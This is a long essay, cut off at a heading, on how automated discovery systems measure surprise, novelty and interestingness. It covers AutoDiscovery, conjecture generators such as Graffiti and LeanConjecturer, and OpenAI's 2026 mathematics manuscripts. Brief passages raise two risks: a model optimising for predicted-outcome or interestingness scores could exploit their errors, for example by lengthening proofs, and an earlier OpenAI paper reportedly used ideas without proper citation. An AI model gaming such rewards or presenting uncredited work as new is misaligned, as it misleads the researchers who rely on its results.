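Most scientific claims have no verifier as reliable as a proof checker. Scientists check them with statistical tests, which sometimes pass a false hypothesis by chance.

Suppose a test passes 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate). A laboratory uses it on 1,000 hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.5, meaning that each had an even chance of being true before the test, and on 1,000 long shots with a prior probability of 0.05.

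| Prior probability | True hypotheses that pass | False hypotheses that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |

Of all the results that pass, 86% are true. If the laboratory announces only the long shots, because they are more surprising, the share falls to 46%. A correctness gate doesn't prevent this, since every announced result has passed the test. Rewarding surprise among results that pass an imperfect check therefore favours false ones. If the laboratory seeks out even less likely hypotheses, with a prior of 0.01, only 14% of those that pass are true.

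A result can also be surprising when a hypothesis that everyone believed fails its test. These surprises are even less reliable with this test. Of 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 0.95, 190 of the 950 true ones fail and about 48 of the 50 false ones fail, so four out of five failures are mistakes.

One remedy is to treat surprise as a reason to repeat a test rather than to believe its result. If the laboratory retests the long shots that passed, using new data, about 32 true ones and two false ones pass again, so 93% of the survivors are true. However, eight real discoveries fail the second test.

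### A search that follows surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising findings in a dataset without a research question from its user. In each round, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis that predicts the outcome. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yeses. Other copies of the model then write the Python code for the experiment, analyse the output and check whether the experiment followed the plan. Finally, the system shows the model the results and asks the same question 30 more times.

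If the model says "true" a times out of n before the experiment and b times out of n after it, the system represents its beliefs as two beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

before: Beta(1 + a, 1 + n − a)

after: Beta(1 + a + b, 1 + (n − a) + (n − b)).

Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. A finding counts as a surprise only if the average belief also reaches or crosses 0.5. Suppose the model outputs "true" 24 times before the experiment and three times after it. The average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the finding counts as a surprise. If the model instead outputs "true" 12 times after the experiment, the finding doesn't count, because the average falls only to 0.60.

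Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, so the hypotheses form a tree. To choose which branch to extend, the system gives each one the score

surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to its parent) / visits to the branch).

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours rarely tried branches, and C sets the balance between them. The limit on a hypothesis's offshoots also grows with its visits, so the search can't use its whole budget on one early success.

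The researchers tested the system on 21 datasets, on subjects including mortgages, freshwater fish and Alzheimer's disease, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. The system found 5–29% more surprises than four simpler search methods and came first on 17 datasets. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, a greedy search that always extended the best branch did equally well. In every comparison, the same model supplied both the reward and the final score. The results therefore show that tree search efficiently finds results that surprise GPT-4o, but not whether those results are discoveries.

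### Does it surprise anyone else?

Three people with a master's degree or PhD in a scientific or technical subject rated each of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets. Of the findings that were surprising by the Bayesian measure, 67% also surprised the raters. For searches that followed the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%. This is good evidence that measuring a shift in a model's beliefs works better than asking the model what surprises it.

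Agarwal and colleagues overstate the raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They recruited the raters through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and the typical rater judged 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes. The raters most familiar with a dataset were surprised by 62% of the findings. The figures for low, medium and high familiarity are all below the overall figure of 67%, so that figure can't be a simple average of them.

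A more serious difficulty is that we would expect a high rate of human surprise from errors as well as from real discoveries. The survey asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis, and its description doesn't mention showing them the result. "Surprise" therefore probably means that a rater's belief disagreed with the experiment. If the experiment produced a false positive, a rater who rightly doubted the hypothesis would count as surprised.

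The raters found the results of all four searches about equally interesting (average ratings of 0.73 to 0.76 out of 1) and equally useful (0.78 to 0.80). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. Another possibility is that unexpected results are no more interesting than others, at least to people outside the field.

Surprise to the model is also a weak sign of novelty to the field. Agarwal and colleagues chose datasets associated with leading publications, so a finding that surprises GPT-4o could already be in the paper that came with the data. They acknowledge that the model's surprise is only a proxy and suggest accounting for the literature, as some novelty scores already do.

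### What guards against false positives?

Bayesian updating offers some protection in principle. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.05 and then sees it pass the laboratory's test should raise that to 0.46, which AutoDiscovery wouldn't count as a surprise because it is below 0.5. But this requires weighing the evidence properly, which GPT-4o did not do unaided. It was at first 96% confident that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it was 51% confident, as if its initial confidence had not counted. Combining the two sets of answers with the Bayesian formula gave 74%.

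The formula restores the prior belief but gives every experiment the same weight, whether it used 80 patients or 80,000. If none of the model's first 30 answers are "true" and all of the last 30 are, its average belief rises from 0.03 to 0.50, just enough to count as a surprise. With the laboratory's test, the correct figure would be about 0.34. An update in February 2026 lets users change the weight of the evidence, so a cautious user can make fewer results count as surprising. It also replaced the yes-or-no question with five levels of confidence, because yes-or-no answers had exaggerated the model's beliefs.

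Testing many hypotheses can also produce many false positives. If a system tests 500 false hypotheses at a 5% false-positive rate, about 25 will pass. *AUTODISCOVERY* does not describe correcting for this or retesting surprising findings on fresh data. The researchers checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out, but a valid experiment can still give a false positive. They warn that the system may produce spurious findings without human oversight.

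*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) cites several statistical methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false, as new hypotheses keep arriving. These methods would help, but limiting the overall rate isn't enough if the system then promotes its most surprising results. In the laboratory's case, 14% of all passing results were false, compared with 54% of the long shots. The long shots need a stricter threshold of their own or a second test.

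### Follow-ups in 2026

Some of AutoDiscovery's surprises were repetitive. The system asked for the model's prior belief about each hypothesis without accounting for earlier findings, so a finding could count as surprising and its obvious consequences could then count as surprising too. In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses alongside the five most similar earlier results. They judged that 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science were largely predictable from those results.

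The researchers then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior belief. On average, the number of surprises among 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to about 53, a net drop of 37.5%. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some hypotheses became surprising only once the model had seen the earlier results.

Using the corrected measure as the reward made almost no difference to what the search found. Changing how the system picked its next hypothesis worked better. The new version discards duplicates and any hypothesis for which earlier results already change the model's belief substantially, then picks the candidate least similar to past ones. It found 31% more surprises by the corrected measure than the original system did, and 13% more than the original did after duplicates were removed.

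This makes the search less redundant but not more accurate. An early false positive could mislead the later search, because the system treats it as evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. A repeat of a surprising experiment is a near-duplicate by design, so a system with these filters would need a separate budget for replication.

An outside comparison was less favourable to AutoDiscovery. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) gave five systems 40 datasets without questions and allowed 40 runs of code for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every claim from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis supported it, and separately for how much it added to a routine first look at the data. The last column counts claims that scored at least 4 on both.

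| System | Average support | Average value | Claims | High on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 387 | 36 |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 351 | 16 |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 250 | 52 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 |

OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites an analysis program and keeps the versions that a judge prefers, made the best-supported claims, so a score for support alone would have ranked it first. But its claims were also the least valuable. About a fifth of them only reported that data were available or in the right format, and most of the rest were simple associations or summary statistics.

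AutoDiscovery produced fewer good claims than the plain coding agent, which had no special search method. But Chen, Liu and Yang built the winning system, and 40 runs is a small budget for a method designed to test 500 hypotheses. Two human annotators scored samples of the claims and agreed fairly well with the judge. Nobody tested the claims on new data, so "support" means only that a claim matched its own analysis.

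StatefulDiscovery uses surprise more cautiously. An unexpected result can prompt a new investigation, but the claim gets no extra credit for being unexpected. The system tests each hypothesis alongside alternative explanations and checks for artefacts. In one example, faster reading seemed to reduce accuracy more in dyslexic readers than in others. The effect was statistically significant, but a robustness check was inconclusive, so the system made only a cautious claim.

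### Research ideas before and after testing

Reviewers often have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In 2024, Chenglei Si's group at Stanford compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and 79 expert reviewers rated them without knowing their source. The system's ideas scored significantly higher for novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that, in early studies of this kind, models' ideas seem highly novel but are often less feasible or less well grounded than people's.

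In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received one idea at random. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which reviewers judged without knowing where the idea came from. There were 58 reviewers in total. The table gives the ideas' average scores out of 10.

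| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four scores and finished below the human ideas, though that final difference is less certain. It was not significant when each idea counted once. When each of the 181 reviews counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

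Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers had changed only experimental details, about three per project. Six of the AI ideas included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the result.

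Si and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what reviewers could see. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and also whether baselines were missing or the method needed a lot of computing. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Scores before and after testing were only weakly correlated in most cases.

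The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become older when it fails. Reviewers may have confused novelty with promise, or the finished papers may have made similarities to earlier work easier to see. The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the most impressive of thousands of untested ideas favours those that look better than they are, much as announcing only surprising results favours false positives.

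The study covers one kind of research and a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how good current models' ideas are, but its lesson about scoring applies more widely. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how ideas will turn out, which would take far less time than 100 hours of work on each. But a system that optimised its ideas for those predictions could learn to exploit their errors, so someone would still have to carry out a sample of the ideas.

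### Scoring answers without a verifier

When no test is available, one option is to reward people for agreeing with one another. But then everyone can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. If volunteers who measure air pollution are paid for matching their neighbours, they can all report "normal" without looking at their instruments. Training a model on its own majority vote creates a similar incentive.

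In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict. Each person gives an answer and also estimates how many others will give each possible answer. The main part of the score is

log(share of people who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

A second part rewards accurate predictions.

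Suppose 100 people name the capital of Australia. Sixty say Sydney and expect 85% of people to agree with them. Forty correctly say Canberra, but they know Sydney is a common mistake and expect only 35% to say Canberra. The geometric mean of the predictions is 76% for Sydney and 21% for Canberra. In base 2, Sydney scores log(0.60/0.76), about −0.3, and Canberra scores log(0.40/0.21), about 0.9. Canberra scores higher even though fewer people chose it, because it is more popular than people expected.

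The method is meant to give people the highest expected score for answering honestly, provided everyone else does too. Someone who sincerely holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than other people realise, since their own case is evidence for it. But a sincere answer can be wrong and still score well. If 10% of people believe in a conspiracy theory and the typical prediction is that 3% do, the theory gets a high score.

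Goel, in *On The Truthfulness of ‘Surprisingly Likely’ Responses of Large Language Models*, tried a similar criterion on models that are now several generations old. Base versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 had to choose among the listed answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. Instead of the most probable answer, Goel selected the one with the highest ratio

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?").

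The denominator of the ratio is the answer's probability when the model sees only a question mark. The logarithm of the ratio is essentially the mutual information score that earlier researchers used to discourage dull chatbot replies.

Goel illustrates the idea with a question about the seat of the Dutch government. Amsterdam is a likely answer to many questions about Dutch cities, so its high probability is weak evidence that it is correct. The Hague is a rare answer in general, so a moderate probability after this question is stronger evidence.

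| Model | Most probable answer correct | Highest-ratio answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 42% | 51% |
| GPT-2, largest | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | 34% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2, 70B | 37% | 58% |

The gains look large partly because the starting point was low. About 46% of the listed answers are correct, so picking at random would have worked better than picking the most probable answer for all of these models. For GPT-2, the ratio did only slightly better than chance. For the 7B version of LLaMA-2, a simpler method that apparently just corrects for answer length reached 54%, so most of that model's 24-point gain was possible without considering surprise.

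TruthfulQA is also an unusually favourable test, because on most other questions the popular answer is right. The ratio can fail even on misconceptions that people mention mainly in reply to one question. "Seven years of bad luck" is a rare phrase in general but a very common answer when someone asks what happens if you smash a mirror, so this method could easily select it.

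## When a theorem is proved and new, is it worth having?

Mathematics is a good field for studying what makes a result worth having besides being correct and new, because a theorem that passes a proof checker doesn't need a second test on new data.

The equation 48,271,906,553,817 + 91,604,772,318,469 = 139,876,678,872,286 is a theorem, and it is almost certainly new. There are about 8 × 10²⁷ sums of two 14-digit numbers, more than eight billion people could have written down since the Big Bang at one per second each. But no mathematician would want this theorem. Since the 1970s, programmers have been trying to write rules that reject theorems like it and keep the interesting ones.

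### Rules of thumb in AM and HR

Douglas Lenat described a program called AM in his 1976 PhD thesis at Stanford. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and more than two hundred hand-written rules of thumb. Some rules created new concepts from old ones. Others rated concepts and tasks numerically, and AM always did the highest-rated task next. One rule favoured extreme cases, which led AM from counting divisors to studying numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM later arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

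AM couldn't prove anything, and its successes were hard to interpret because Lenat had chosen both the starting concepts and the rules. In 1984, he and John Seely Brown credited part of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its definitions. Lisp is so close to mathematical notation that a small change to a meaningful definition often produces another meaningful one.

Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, combined several measures of interestingness. Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh discussed such measures in *On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (2000). A concept scored higher if it applied to more of the known examples, if its definition took fewer steps, and if few other concepts sorted the examples in the same way. HR also rated conjectures. A conjecture that two definitions always pick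 out the same objects counted as more surprising if the definitions had little in common.

HR came up with "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by their number of divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. One neat property is that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. If a number isn't a square, its divisors form pairs that multiply to the number, so it has an even number of divisors, and an even number can't divide an odd one. Two mathematicians had already written about these numbers in 1990, calling them "tau numbers", but HR's novelty measure compared concepts only with others HR had produced.

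### Graffiti's Dalmatian heuristic

Siemion Fajtlowicz began work in the 1980s on Graffiti, a program that proposed inequalities about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). It later used a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a conjectured bound only if it holds for every known object and improves on all the existing bounds for at least one of those objects.

A small example uses parties of five people, with a line between any two who know each other. The aim is to find a lower bound on the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. The program has three parties stored. At the first, a host knows four guests who don't know one another, so the largest group is 4. At the second, all five people sit in a ring and each knows only their two neighbours, so it is 2. At the third, everybody knows everybody, so it is 1. In the table, n is the number of people and d is the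 most acquaintances anyone at the party has.

| Conjecture: the largest group is at least | Host (actual: 4) | Ring (actual: 2) | All acquainted (actual: 1) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keep, as the first bound |
| n/(d + 1) | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | Keep, better for the ring |
| n/(d + 2) | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.83 | Reject, never better |
| d | 4 | 2 | 4 | Reject, false for the third party |
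| The number of people with exactly one acquaintance | 4 | 0 | 0 | Keep, better for the host |

The third conjecture is true, and so are n/(d + 3), n/(d + 4) and so on forever. Correctness-only scoring would accept them all. The heuristic rejects them because n/(d + 1) is always a stronger bound. It also keeps the list short. If the program drops any bound that newer ones have made redundant, each remaining bound must be the best for at least one party, so there can't be more bounds than parties.

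The last conjecture is false. If only two people come to the party and they know each other, each has one acquaintance, but the largest group of mutual strangers is a single person. Once someone adds this party to the file, the conjecture fails the first test and is discarded.

The Dalmatian heuristic removes redundant conjectures but not dull ones, because a sharp bound on a quantity nobody cares about would survive. Fajtlowicz still had to choose quantities that mathematicians wanted to know about. He seems to have chosen well, since Graffiti's conjectures attracted serious attention. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them, that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by an edge.

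### Thousands of conjectures and two filters

Language models can now write conjectures much faster than people can read them. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. They asked it for new theorems "with slight variations in content" and told it to leave out the proofs. They added the new conjectures from each round to the material for the next, for up to 15 rounds.

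The system first checks that Lean can read the statement. It then runs exact?, a Lean command that searches Mathlib and the system's own earlier conjectures for a theorem that proves the statement directly. Including the earlier conjectures lets the search catch repeats. Finally, the system runs aesop, a Lean tactic that tries to build a proof from standard steps, and counts the conjecture as non-trivial if aesop can't prove it.

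| Stage | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 |
| Readable by Lean | 10,950 |
| Not found by the library search | 4,130 |
| Not proved by aesop | 3,776 |

The library search did most of the work. It removed 62% of the readable conjectures, while aesop removed only 9% of those that remained.

The 3,776 conjectures that passed both filters aren't all theorems. False statements always pass, because neither filter can prove them. Onda and colleagues gave a strong prover 128 attempts at each of 192 unfiltered conjectures about topology. It proved 47, and after long training on these conjectures and some related ones, it proved 50. The other 142 were either false or too hard for it. The number of successful attempts more than doubled, so training mostly made the prover more reliable on conjectures it could already prove.

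The proved theorems are also less impressive than "non-trivial" suggests. At least seven of those that Onda and colleagues print have an assumption that isn't needed. One states that if a set is semi-open (a weaker version of "open"), its interior lies within the interior of its closure, but this is true of every set. Others state that the empty set is semi-open, and that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open. Slight variations like these may be quite useful for training a prover, which was the main purpose, but most of them are worth very little as discoveries.

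In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, Das (2026) makes a similar criticism using the Birch test, the mathematician Bryan Birch's proposed standard for discoveries by machines. The machine must make the discovery without human intervention, the discovery must uncover a concrete mathematical structure, and it must be important enough to spark new research. Das argues that LeanConjecturer fails the last two conditions and presents HypothesiX, an agent based on GPT-5, as progress towards meeting them.

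The main example from HypothesiX concerns twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The agent defined a new function that groups the primes up to x by their remainder after division by a chosen number Q. For each pair of remainders r and r + 2 that have no factor in common with Q, the function takes the size of the smaller group, then adds these sizes together. HypothesiX conjectured that the number of twin-prime pairs up to x is at most this total plus 2, for any x of at least 7 and any Q that is divisible by 6 and has no repeated prime factor.

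Das checked the conjecture for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with x up to a million, and judged it beyond the reach of current methods. But it is false for Q = 2,310, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11. Twin-prime pairs start at 3, 5 and 11, so there are three pairs when x is 11. Every prime up to 11 divides 2,310, so the total is 0 and the conjecture allows only two pairs. Graffiti's first test would have rejected the conjecture if one more value of Q, 2,310, had been on file. The function may still prove useful, but its importance is hard to judge when the first claim about it fails so early.

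### A verdict on novelty

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) combines tests like LeanConjecturer's into AViD Journal, a system that assesses the novelty of each theorem in a mathematical paper. A language model first translates the theorem into Lean. AViD then takes the following steps, stopping as soon as it can give a verdict.

1. It tries six automatic tactics. If one of them proves the theorem, the verdict is "trivial".
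2. It searches Mathlib. If the theorem is there, AViD compares the two proofs and calls the submitted one either new or redundant.
3. It searches two indexes of published theorems, with 9.2 million and 8.07 million statements. A language model compares the theorem with whatever turns up. An equivalent theorem means "known in the literature", and a more general or more specific one goes to a human reviewer.
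4. If nothing relevant turns up, the verdict is "new statement".

Two further verdicts cover cases where AViD can't compare the proofs, which makes eight in all.

AViD compares two proofs by listing the definitions and earlier theorems that each one uses. The distance between them is the fraction of all the listed items that only one proof uses, and proofs more than 0.5 apart count as different. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 items, a distance of 0.72. But when Porto compared Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, the translation into Lean had erased the difference between them by turning both into a call to the same Mathlib theorem.

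The triviality test gave the expected result for all 22 theorems where Porto had a clear expectation. It classed 2 + 2 = 4 as trivial, and the same tactics should prove the 14-digit sum. It classed "the sum of n even numbers is even" as non-trivial, because the proof needs a step that the tactics don't try. "Non-trivial" therefore means only that a few programs failed to find a proof within a time limit.

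A result can also be easy to check and very important. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He found it with the help of a language model, and a computer can check it in seconds. A tactic that does algebra might confirm the example as easily as it confirms a sum, and AViD would then label both trivial. The example was hard to find, but a test that starts from the finished statement can't measure that difficulty.

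AViD did much worse on real papers. Porto selected five papers whose authors had withdrawn them because someone else had already proved the result, along with five ordinary papers for comparison. The model produced Lean statements for seven of the ten, but only four were faithful to the original theorems. All four came from withdrawn papers, and AViD didn't detect any of them as duplicates.

Gaps in the search indexes were the main cause. One withdrawn result dated back to Hardy and Littlewood in about 1928, and neither index contained it. Porto then searched by name for 12 earlier works identified in the withdrawal notices and found none of them. An incomplete reference set also led to OpenAI's mistaken claim about Erdős problems in October 2025. On this evidence, "new statement" in AViD means little more than that the statement is not in these indexes.

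Some of the translations were also wrong in ways that Lean couldn't detect. In one early run, the model had to define congruent numbers, which are the areas of certain right-angled triangles. It wrote a definition that was true of every number, and Lean accepted it. Any verdict on such a translation applies to a different theorem from the one in the paper.

### Surprising steps in a proof

A theorem can also be valuable for the ideas in its proof. In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) try to measure how much of a machine-written proof goes beyond what Mathlib already contains.

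Proof perplexity starts with two scores for each step, both between 0 and 1. For the first, an automatic prover tries to rebuild the step using only Mathlib and the earlier steps. If the original step has size w and the rebuilt version has size v, the score is 1 − v/w, so a step scores close to 1 when its rebuilt version is much smaller than the original. The second score measures how typical the step's structure is of some area of Mathlib. The lower of the two is the step's recoverability, and its negative logarithm is the step's surprisal. Proof perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, with larger steps counting for more.

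Das and Banerjee tested this on a proof by Claude about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on a single line, and Claude's proof covers about two thirds of them. The proof scored 388 out of 501. Steps with a recoverability of 0.2 or less made up 96% of its total size.

Three of the steps show what the score rewards. The maximum surprisal is 6.22.

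| Step | Size | Size when rebuilt | Rebuilding score | Typicality score | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of an integral | 64,703,611 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 6.08 |
| Rank-trace inequality | 150 | 13 | 0.91 | 0.048 | 3.04 |
| Von Neumann's trace inequality | 85 | 85 | 0.002 | 0.446 | 6.22 |

In its own report on the proof, Anthropic identifies the rank-trace inequality as the new idea. The inequality counts as surprising, which Das and Banerjee take as independent support for the measure. But the derivative, which the prover rebuilt with almost no effort, has twice the surprisal. The derivative is also more than 400,000 times as large, so it has a huge effect on the average and the new idea has almost none.

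Von Neumann's inequality has the maximum surprisal even though it dates from 1937, because nobody had added it to Mathlib. Das and Banerjee acknowledge that the score shows only that a step can't be recovered from Mathlib. Of the 2,399 steps in the proof, 1,992 (about five sixths) have the lowest possible recoverability, so the measure can't distinguish among them. The main results also cover only this one proof, and without scores for ordinary proofs by people, we can't tell whether 388 is high.

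### Learning from what mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes mathematics as aiming at a minimal framework from which people can rebuild everything known, and counts a theorem as interesting if it belongs in that framework. Nobody can measure this directly, so Gangloff's proxy is whether mathematicians have already given the theorem a prominent place in their writing.

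Mathlib provides three signs of a theorem's prominence. Its contributors list the main results at the top of many files, 3,205 theorems in all. Curators keep lists of important theorems, such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems". And 1,684 theorems have a name in their documentation, such as "Fermat's little theorem". The three groups overlap very little.

Gangloff then describes each theorem by properties that a program can calculate as soon as the theorem is proved. These include the lengths of the statement and the proof, the length of the chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, the number of subfields those results come from, and how much the theorem differs from earlier ones. A statistical model learns a weight for each property and scores the theorem by the weighted sum. To test the model, Gangloff pairs a theorem that people singled out with one from the same subfield that they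 didn't, and checks whether the model ranks the first higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| How often later proofs use the theorem | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| All properties known at the start | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
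| All properties and the language model | 81% | 87% | 84% |

No single property did as well as the full set, and adding later use to the full set made no difference. When the language model was also given the proof, it matched the full set on main results and named theorems and did better on the curated lists, apparently because it had learned which theorems people teach and survey.

In general, the preferred theorems have a long proof for a short statement and draw on a long chain of results from several subfields. One set of weights worked almost equally well for all three groups, and giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights didn't help. Some of these preferences also held in two other formal libraries. But in Metamath, one of the two, the Mathlib weights ranked theorems with a name that isn't a person's below ordinary ones. These include elementary laws, such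 as the commutative law, which are important despite their short proofs.

These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the problem a conjecture-writing system faces. No mathematician rated the theorems, and authors can highlight a result for reasons other than its importance, such as teaching. More importantly, someone had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth including. The model learned to tell main results from supporting ones, but it was not tested on trivial truths such as 14-digit sums.

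Gangloff also ran a harder test, in which a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 prominent theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and the statistical model had to pick the original out of each group. It chose correctly in 62% of the groups. Most of that success came from the text before the theorem in its Mathlib file, which often leads up to the theorem and so gives away the answer. Without that text, it chose correctly in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even this small advantage largely disappeared with kinds of variant that weren't in its training data, and it chose special cases over the original theorems. LeanConjecturer prompts for slight variations, so a system like it would need to tell a theorem from its dull variants.

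New definitions are also hard to judge. The properties known at the start identified Mathlib's main definitions only 61% of the time, while how often people later used them identified them 68% of the time. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep a new definition provisionally and see whether it proves useful.

The weights would also be risky as a training reward, because they favour long proofs and a model can easily lengthen a proof without improving the theorem.

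### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

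Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, revised 14 others, and had a Lean version of about 42% of the main results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives the number as 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, also 42%. The Economist, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), counts 127 solved problems with formal code, about a third of the 372. The figures probably differ because some count manuscripts and others count problems. Either way, people still had to check most of the collection themselves.

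The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Economist adds that the company released no data on which problems the model couldn't solve.

Tom's Hardware, citing The Verge, reports that researchers found results others had already obtained and explanations that made no sense. OpenAI had faced a similar complaint about an earlier paper. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of that paper's most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly.

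Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the value of the new collection. The strongest praise was for a theorem about the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the function has no zeros with real part above 1/2, and the model claimed to have proved that it has none with real part above 7/8. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for it.

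ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the author who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

A third group objected to the whole approach. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that companies which use open problems as benchmarks may shut down lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by the October release. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, as saying that people pose problems because they "represent interesting journeys" and that AI models "just skip to the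 end".

These opinions are compatible because they concern different things. Kontorovich was praising a fact about the zeta function, which is valuable however it was obtained. The senior colleague wanted a proof he could learn from. The medallists and Cepelewicz were defending the ideas people discover while a problem is still open. A true and new theorem can therefore be a gain for one mathematician and a loss for another, and a single score for interestingness would hide the difference.

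The release also doesn't test whether a machine can choose worthwhile problems, because people posed the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open, and reports that the solved problems included 90 from a list of the top 500 in mathematics. Mathematicians had decided long before that those problems were interesting. OpenAI also chose which answers to publish, which removed much of the dull output that a fair test would need to include. The consequences and companion results in each family might be better evidence if the model chose which ones to prove, but the early reactions were mostly about the famous problems.

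## Must a system that avoids errors produce dull output?

Systems such as LeanConjecturer write a lot of correct but worthless mathematics. Better engineering might fix that, or some dull output might be unavoidable. Since 2024, theoretical computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this question. Their answers depend on how they define breadth and on whether the system learns from anything besides correct examples.

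### A guessing game

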